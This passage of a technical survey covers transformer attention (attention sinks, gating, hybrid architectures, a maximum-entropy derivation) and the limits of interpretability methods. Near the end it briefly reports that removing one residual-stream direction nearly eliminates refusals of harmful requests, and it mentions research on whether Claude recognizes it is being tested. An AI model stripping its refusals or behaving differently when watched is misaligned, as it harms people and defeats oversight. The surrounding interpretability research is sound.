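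The other four variants keep over 92% of the standard model's accuracy, but random guessing would reach 77% of it. The random-fixed variant's margin over chance is only about two thirds of the standard model's. Perplexity roughly doubles in the last three variants. Their accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, is between 1.3% and 3.3%, compared with 22.9% for standard attention.

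All six variants do much better when they alternate with standard layers. Much of this improvement comes from the standard layers, since even the alternating MLP model reaches 48.7% accuracy. Adding any kind of mixing to the remaining layers lowers perplexity from 45.8 to about 39, close to the standard model's. The non-approximate variant beats the standard model by one point of accuracy, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because one of the seven tasks has a standard error of about five points.

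These results limit what several accounts of attention can explain. Kernel regression and memory retrieval both describe attention as matching queries to keys. In the random-fixed variant, the attention weights are the same for every text, so they cannot reflect any match, yet half the layers can use such weights with little loss in performance. These accounts may be right about some layers, but they don't explain why a transformer would need matching in all of them.

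The non-approximate variant's failure depended on another part of the model. When every layer used the variant, some scores exceeded 1,000 before the softmax, whereas in the alternating model they stayed below 10. Xue and colleagues later trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version that normalizes queries and keys. With the variant in every layer, this model trained successfully and reached 51.1%, compared with 54.2% for standard attention, though its perplexity was still more than twice as high. The original collapse is therefore better evidence of unstable training than of a limit on what the variant can compute.

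Xue and colleagues also tried other arrangements of the layers. Perplexity stayed around 40 for the two variants tested when only a quarter of the layers used standard attention, but the non-approximate variant's perplexity rose above 400 when only the last layer did.

Comparisons between small models can also reverse as the models grow. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared softmax attention with DeltaNet layers. DeltaNet's perplexity was lower by 2.79 with token vectors of length 128 and by 1.12 with vectors of length 512. At length 1,024, softmax attention had the lower perplexity, by 0.10.

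### Why heads attend to the first token

Softmax cannot give every token a weight of zero, which is a problem when a head's output would not be useful. If all three tokens in the running example had a score of 0, the head would still output the average of their values, about (4.7, 4.7). To output almost nothing, the head needs a token with a high score and a value close to zero. Suppose a token whose score has an exponential of 93 and whose value is (0, 0) comes before the other three. The original three weights shrink from 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and the output shrinks from (5, 3) to (0.35, 0.21).

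The first token of a text suits this role because it is always present and every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that, under a causal mask, no other token can change the first token's vector through attention.

Xiao and colleagues discovered these attention sinks in 2023, while adapting language models to continuous streams of text. Models that discarded their oldest tokens to save memory broke down once the first few were gone, but worked again if those were kept. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20% to 50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text.

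*BOS Summary* (2026) reviews several other explanations for sinks. One is that they result from massive activations, enormous values in a few coordinates of certain token vectors. Another is that sinks limit how much tokens mix, which fits the measurements by Súkeník and colleagues. A third is that a sink encodes information about the whole input and so affects the model's output. This last explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier evidence that heads focused on a sink can be idle, though sinks may serve different purposes in different heads and models.

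*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a start marker also develop sinks at the first position. In LLaMA and Mistral models, however, the sink disappears if the input is just the first token repeated. These models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects only the attention scores. Identical tokens have equal values, and the average of equal values is the same whatever the weights, so the tokens stay identical in every layer and nothing distinguishes the first.

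Softmax may not be necessary for the first token to dominate either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model without softmax attention, by rewriting its updates as weights between pairs of tokens. The first token's share of the weight grew with depth and was dominant in the final layers. These weights don't have to sum to one, so something other than that constraint must cause the concentration.

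### Gates that let a head stay silent

If heads use the first token to keep their output small, giving them another way to do so should make the sink unnecessary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 variants of a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The most effective version computes these numbers from the attending token's vector. In the example, a gate of 0.07 would reduce (5, 3) to (0.35, 0.21) without any attention to a first token.

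The models below have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The massive activations column gives the largest entry in the token vectors, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Largest entry | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
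| On the output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

This pattern supports the idea that sinks let a head add almost nothing to the output. The first two gates can shut off one head's output at one token, and they nearly eliminate the sink. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't shut off a head's output, and it leaves the sink almost unchanged. A gate on the values depends on the token that a head reads from, so it can't shut off the head's output for one query and leave it on for another.

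Gating the values also produced evidence against the idea that massive activations cause attention sinks. The gate reduced the largest activation by almost 90%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks can exist without massive activations.

Removing the sink does not fully explain why gated models predict better. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 left the sink intact but still achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity, because a gate between W_V and W_O stops the two matrices from acting as one. Normalizing each head's output also separates them, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no extra parameters.

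Gated models could also be trained at higher learning rates and performed better on long texts. Two smaller models, one gated and one ungated, scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark with a context of 32,000 tokens. After the researchers extended the context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect performance on longer texts.

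A remedy that takes less computation adds a learned constant to the denominator of softmax, so that a head's weights can sum to less than one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses it in the open-weight models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The constant worked less well in a test reported in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the designers left the constant out. The constant may have fallen short because it is the same for every query, while a query's score with the first token can vary. The gate that was the same for every input also left most of the sink in place.

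### What current models use, and the reasons their designers give

Technical reports justify changes to attention mainly as ways to save compute and memory. In standard attention, the model scores each new token against every earlier one and has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Designers can calculate how much compute and memory a model will need before training it, but they have to find out by experiment how well it will predict text.

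DeepSeek-V4 handles texts of up to a million tokens by alternating two kinds of compressed softmax attention. One merges every four tokens into a single entry, and each query attends only to the 512 or 1,024 entries that match it best. The other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries. Nearly all layers also attend directly to the last 128 tokens. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of its predecessor's computation for each new token and 10% of the memory for keys and values.

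Each compressed entry serves as both key and value. DeepSeek does this for efficiency, while the memory account needs a similar tie between keys and values for its energy function. As a side effect, the values now encode their token's position, as the keys do, so the designers have to rotate each head's output back to make those positions relative to the current token.

By September 2026, DeepSeek had dropped this alternation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer model that uses an improved version of the first kind of attention in all but two layers. The upper 20 layers compute their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20 instead of from their own token vectors. Most prompt tokens can therefore skip these layers, which suits AI agents that read far more text than they write. The model stores 890 bytes per token for long-range attention, about a quarter as much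 as the smaller V4 model.

This design departs from the particle account, in which each layer compares tokens in the positions where the previous layer left them. It fits Xue and colleagues' finding that queries and keys don't always have to come from the current layer, though DeepSeek changed only the source of the keys and values.

Other designs replace most softmax layers with linear ones. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3.5 family keep softmax attention in every fourth layer and use a gated form of DeltaNet in the rest. Solar Open 2 and the experimental models in *FG²-GDN* (2026) use the same ratio. The limited memory of linear layers explains why designers keep some softmax layers, and test-time regression can explain the form of a DeltaNet layer, but neither argument determines the ratio.

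Designers look for the best ratio of full attention to other types of attention by experiment. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) compared mixtures of full attention and a type that summarizes earlier text. A larger share of full attention improved general ability but made retrieval from long texts worse. Even so, a model with some full-attention layers retrieved distant facts more reliably than one with none. The report hypothesizes that those layers combine information from different parts of the text.

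Mellum 2's designers rejected the Qwen recipe because every mixed design they tried was slower than pure attention for the model's main use, which is assisting programmers in a code editor. There, the model handles one short request at a time. The designers attribute the slowness to immature software and intend to try mixed designs again.

Designers also keep parts out of caution, even when nobody has shown them to be necessary. The *DeepSeek-V4* report says that, to reduce risk, the team kept many components it had already tested, which made the architecture relatively complex. It also describes two techniques that kept training stable and says that their principles "remain insufficiently understood". Both concern the feed-forward layers, so the lack of theory extends beyond attention.

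### Deriving attention from maximum entropy

CRATE was an attempt to derive a transformer from a goal for its token vectors. *Emergence of the Transformer Architecture as the Score of Entropic Laws* (Greco, 2026) starts instead from a statistical model of language, using the principle of maximum entropy. This principle selects the distribution closest to a structureless one among those that reproduce a measured quantity. If a die averages 4.5 instead of 3.5, the principle makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower number. A Lagrange multiplier sets this ratio.

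In Greco's structureless language, the tokens of a sentence are independent points spread evenly over a sphere. The derivation depends on which quantity the model must reproduce. Greco shows that if it is a simple sum over pairs of tokens, each token contributes with a fixed weight and tokens don't compete for attention.

Greco introduces competition by assuming Luce's choice axiom from decision theory, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. In the three-token example, the first token has twice the weight of the second whether or not a mask removes the third. The axiom leads to softmax weights but allows almost any function of two tokens as the score. Greco expands that function into a series and keeps only the simplest term that relates the two tokens, which is the usual score xᵀW_QᵀW_Ky.

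The constraint is to reproduce the average product of each token with its own attention output. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier is a matrix V, which serves as the value matrix. V is separate from the query–key product, as in real transformers, whereas the energy account ties the two together. Using several choice rules at once gives several attention heads.

The score of the last token here means the direction in which moving the token would make it more probable. This score has three terms. The first is the output of an attention head, and it is the only one of the three that transformers include. The second pulls the token toward others that attend to it, and the third corrects for how attention weights change as the token moves.

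To remove the other two, Greco adds a causal mask and pairs each token's attention output with the next token. If a is the attention output at the end of the context, the last token y of a sentence with n tokens then has a probability density proportional to

exp(yᵀVa/(n − 1))

The score is Va/(n − 1) with its component along y removed, and it matches one causal attention head except for the scale. Greco justifies the new pairing by noting that older maximum-entropy language models also paired a summary of the preceding text with the next word.

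This exact match does little to support attention, because the quantity Greco chose already contained the attention output. The same algebra would return any other summary of the context. If a were the output of a recurrent network, for example, the score would contain that output multiplied by V. The case for attention therefore depends on Luce's axiom and the simplified score. DeepSeek-V4 violates the axiom by selecting the best-matching entries, since adding one entry to a text can push another out of the selection.

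The factor 1/(n − 1) is also a problem because it weakens the pull on the last token as the context grows. For the same attention output, the pull is 100 times weaker in a sentence of 1,001 tokens than in one of 11. The prediction therefore becomes less certain with longer context, whereas Olsson and colleagues found that language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones.

Greco uses the score in a procedure for generating the last token. Each step adds a multiple of the score and some random noise, then normalizes the result. This resembles a transformer layer, with the feed-forward part in place of the noise. Greco calls the comparison heuristic because it relies on results for random feed-forward weights, and trained weights are not random. The comparison also fits poorly with the small Bayesian models, in which the feed-forward layers seemed to do most of the numerical updating.

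Greco acknowledges that the derivation doesn't explain depth. The procedure computes the attention output once and reuses it at every step, while a transformer computes it again in every layer. The derivation also keeps the query–key product fixed and only outlines how a model might learn it. It doesn't predict how many layers could work without softmax or what a gate would change, so designers still have to train and compare models to answer those questions.

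## What this means for interpreting learned representations

The account of attention someone chooses changes what they look for in a trained model's vectors. Designers who disagree about attention can train two models and compare their losses, but people interpreting the vectors have no comparable score.

### One output, three readings

In the three-token example, attention weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 average the values (7, 0), (0, 7) and (7, 7) to give (5, 3). An analyst could read this output in at least three ways:

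| Reading | What (5, 3) is | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved memory | A blurred copy of (7, 0), the value with the largest weight | Whether the model's predictions stay the same when (7, 0) replaces (5, 3) |
| Average | A mixture of all three values | How the output shifts when a token drops out; without token 2, it becomes (7, 1.4) |
| Posterior mean | The best guess when (7, 0) has a 4/7 chance of being correct | Whether (7, 0) turns out to be correct in about four of seven such cases |

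The output differs from every stored value, which is a retrieval error if attention is a memory but reflects uncertainty if the output is a posterior mean. In the second case, the first coordinate is 7 with probability 5/7 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. Replacing (5, 3) with (7, 0) would therefore remove the error from a memory but make a Bayesian model overconfident.

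Reading the output as an average is always correct because it only restates the formula, but it predicts the least. The Bayesian reading predicts more, but an analyst can test it only after deciding what the head is estimating, which the formula does not specify.

An attention head's output vector alone cannot show whether it reflects blurring, mixing or uncertainty. The output (5, 3) could come from a head that puts all its weight on one token with that value, which involves none of the three. Finding a quantity that an account predicts also doesn't show that the model uses it. Pythia-410M, for example, hardly used the direction that tracked its uncertainty.

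### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Many researchers have used attention weights, rather than the output vector, to explain predictions, treating the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction. Critics challenged this practice in 2019, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) summarizes the debate.

Jain and Wallace proposed that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of deleting it, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither requirement held in their experiments on several language tasks. Serrano and Smith altered the weights in trained text classifiers and found that a large weight was only a noisy sign of a word's importance.

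Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without retraining the rest of the model to work with them. They instead trained whole models to use different weights. They mostly accepted the evidence on the first requirement, but concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for interpretation, since it can provide one explanation among several. Bibal and colleagues later argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the task, with grammatical tasks among the more favorable cases.

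Both sides in 2019 relied mainly on experiments. Lopardo and colleagues instead calculated what different explanations measure in a one-layer classifier. With a single head, the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to token t's vector is

a_t [W_Vᵀw + (w·v_t − w·o)W_Kᵀq/√d]

where a_t is the token's attention weight, o is the head's output, and w holds the weights of the final layer. The term with W_V gives the effect of changing the token's value, and the term with W_K gives the effect of changing its attention weight. Since a_t multiplies both terms, gradients and attention weights can correlate in such a shallow model. But the gradient also depends on w, which attention weights ignore.

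Suppose w = (1, −1) and a positive score means a favorable review. The output (5, 3) then scores 2:

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution to the score | Score without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 | 4 | −4.67 |
| 2 | 2/7 | −2 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 0 | 2.33 |

The second token has a substantial weight but counts against the prediction. The third contributes nothing, yet removing it still raises the score, because the other two tokens take over its weight.

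LIME, a common explanation method, replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Lopardo and colleagues proved that, for long documents, the importance LIME gives a word is roughly 1.5 times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. In one review they tested, only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word. All the methods gave "questionable" a large weight, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive review.

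"Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability: A Mathematical Perspective" concludes that gradients and LIME reveal more than attention weights, although its formulas cover only one layer, without residual connections or a feed-forward network. Both methods also describe only how the input affects the output, not how the model computes it.

Researchers began removing heads to study the mechanism. Kadem and Zheng trace this shift to studies such as Michel and colleagues' 2019 test of BERT's 144 heads. Most heads contributed little, and those with the largest average weights were not always the most important. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg turned this idea into a test of explanations, in which removing the parts identified as important should harm performance and removing the others should not.

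Whether a model's important heads look interpretable can depend on whether the rest of the model is retrained. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compare two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. When researchers disabled one head and left the others unchanged, the most important heads were usually hard to interpret. When others retrained a model while pushing it to use fewer heads, most of the surviving heads had recognizable roles. Retraining lets the remaining heads adapt, so they may no longer do what they did in the original model.

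### Many attention patterns for one task

Wen and colleagues mainly studied a task simple enough to analyze mathematically, in which a model reads a string of brackets of several types and predicts the next one. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not, because each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would track the open brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to a list and removing it when its partner arrives. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to work this way, by attending to the most recent bracket still open.

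Wen and colleagues analyzed two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output for a bracket depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. They proved that each matched pair of brackets must cancel out in the second layer's attention sum, but the layer doesn't have to locate the most recent open bracket.

The proof uses the fact that inserting matched pairs of brackets into a string doesn't change which bracket should close next. If each pair added a nonzero amount to the sum, enough pairs would outweigh all the other terms. After normalization, the output would no longer depend on which bracket was open, and the model would make mistakes.

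A head with equal attention weights can meet this condition. Suppose each combination of type and depth has its own axis, and a closing bracket has the opposite value to its partner. For the string "[()":

| Bracket | Square, depth 1 | Round, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 |

Only the open square bracket remains, so the feed-forward network can identify "]" as the only valid next closing bracket. Equal weights divide the sum by the number of tokens, but normalization removes that factor.

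Unequal weights work too. If an opening bracket always gets three times the weight of its partner, the balance is restored when the closing bracket's value is three times as large. The ratio only has to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. Many attention patterns satisfy this, including some that look nearly random. Someone who saw only equal attention weights might conclude that the head ignores the bracket structure, because that structure is in the values.

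The proof that balance is enough uses a feed-forward network with six layers, which is deeper than usual, so Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head. The strings had two types of brackets, up to four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on closing brackets. The researchers then compared attention patterns across 40 random starting points, using the sum of squared differences between the weights on one test string:

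| Models compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer replaced by a fixed code for type and depth | 0.24 |
| Purely random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard models differed from one another almost as much as random patterns would. Most of this variation disappeared when the researchers fixed the first layer's output, so the amount of variation depends on how much freedom the rest of the network has. Models forced to use equal attention weights still reached more than 99% accuracy.

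Models with smaller violations of balance also tended to do better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and a training penalty that reduced violations improved accuracy. The attention weights alone are not enough to measure these violations, which also depend on the values.

Interpreting a single weight matrix can also mislead. Wen and colleagues proved that deleting some of the weights in a large random transformer can, with high probability, make it approximate any given smaller one. Two such prunings can approximate smaller transformers that behave differently while keeping exactly the same entries in one chosen matrix. In that case, no one could tell from that matrix which of the two behaviors the network has. The theorem shows what is possible in pruned random networks, so it doesn't show how often trained matrices are this uninformative.

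Clear attention patterns can also mislead. In a four-layer model that Wen and colleagues trained to copy its input, some layers attended mostly to closing brackets, which is irrelevant to copying. The residual connections could carry each token to the output without attention.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable patterns can occur and that their results don't rule out studying larger parts of a network together. The copying account already combines a head's query–key and output–value products. The bracket models show that analysts may also need to include the feed-forward network that processes the attention output.

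### Whether an explanation is unique

Studying more of the network doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that produce the right answers on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits and could interpret each one as, on average, about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They then started instead from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched their steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

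As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. These networks had no attention and very simple tasks, so the counts are weak evidence of how many interpretations a language model would have. They do show that many incompatible interpretations can score perfectly on the usual tests.

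Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved more generally that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the rule that translates the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only linear rules, which assumes that the network encodes information linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that this kind of matching is all-or-nothing, so it cannot rate partial explanations.

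Different circuits in language models don't always implement different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five Pythia models continue a repeated sequence, much as an induction head does. They built the sequences from words in four frequency ranges, plus a mixed control. They then used an automatic method to cut every connection whose removal barely changed the output. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

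The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections, but this is weak evidence that the models process rare words differently. Connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others, and in the four larger models, the connections that most ranges shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same frequency range gave different circuits, so the search method caused much of the variation.

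To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. Testing a circuit less strictly, by keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected component instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern. The study didn't look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

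He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared models that perform equally well. Each prompt introduced two people and broke off just as one was giving something to the other, so the right answer was the recipient's name. The researchers replaced some heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt with a different answer, looking for the smallest set of heads that switched the model to the new answer more than 90% of the time.

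GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seed, needed two. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. With a threshold of 95%, the five models needed either two or three heads, and in one of them the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A small change near the threshold can therefore change the size of a circuit without a comparable change in what the model does. We also can't tell what the heads compute from how many there are, and two heads in one model could compute the same thing as three in another.

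### Whether interpretability needs a theory

Some researchers respond to these problems by judging interpretability by its results. In late 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and expect to be relevant to a larger safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being tested, where simple changes to the model's internal vectors worked better than more complex methods.

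This position also has support from the work of He and colleagues, who calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network. If the acceptable chance of error is α, the average number of trials is at least

log(1/α)/D*

D* is the average information each trial provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the test needs at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. For example, He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback and one without, whose inputs and outputs follow identical probabilities at a chosen delay. Input–output tests at that delay cannot distinguish them, but recording one internal neuron gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

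They then tested 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded the claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed. They confirmed 220 claims, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of these. Every confirmed set of heads also passed a check on new prompts of the same kind. They did all this without having to decide whether attention retrieves memories or computes posterior means.

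The statistical theory still made a difference. Without it, researchers who judged sets of heads by their accuracy on 100 prompts would have accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they would still have accepted 16%.

He and colleagues also tested refusals. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced refusals to at most 1.4%. They needed at most 200 trials per model to confirm that such a direction existed.

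Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to illustrate the limits of such experiments. If changing a vector changes how often a model refuses, the vector affects refusals under the tested conditions, but this does not show that the vector is the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed.

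Some critics of the pragmatic position argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other mechanisms that would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases a question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. They want researchers to state which explanations remain consistent with their evidence and what assumptions would narrow them down.

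*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions behind activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors with those from another input. Researchers usually assume that the components they replace include all the relevant pathways, and that the replacement does not activate pathways the model normally leaves unused. If they miss a relevant pathway, their explanation is incomplete even when it predicts every result they collected.

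Others defend the original goal of fully understanding networks. The essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* argues that understanding a mechanism helps researchers decide between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart. It cites progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model.

Much of what these critics ask for is a theory of evidence rather than a theory of attention. Better rules for interventions could make claims about heads more reliable without settling which of the eight accounts is right. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

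A theory of attention could still help by predicting what a model will do on untested inputs. The best example is the balance condition, which identifies a property that helps models handle much longer strings. But Wen and colleagues knew the grammar and assumed a simple first layer. No account has produced a comparable result for a pretrained language model, and the failed reproduction of the kernel PCA account shows that a plausible theory can lead analysts to look for structure that isn't there.

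Without such a theory, researchers have to find the limits of an explanation by testing. Luger and colleagues could do this for the head that links the tokens of a year, because there were only 1,000 different years to test. But nobody can test every prompt a language model might receive.
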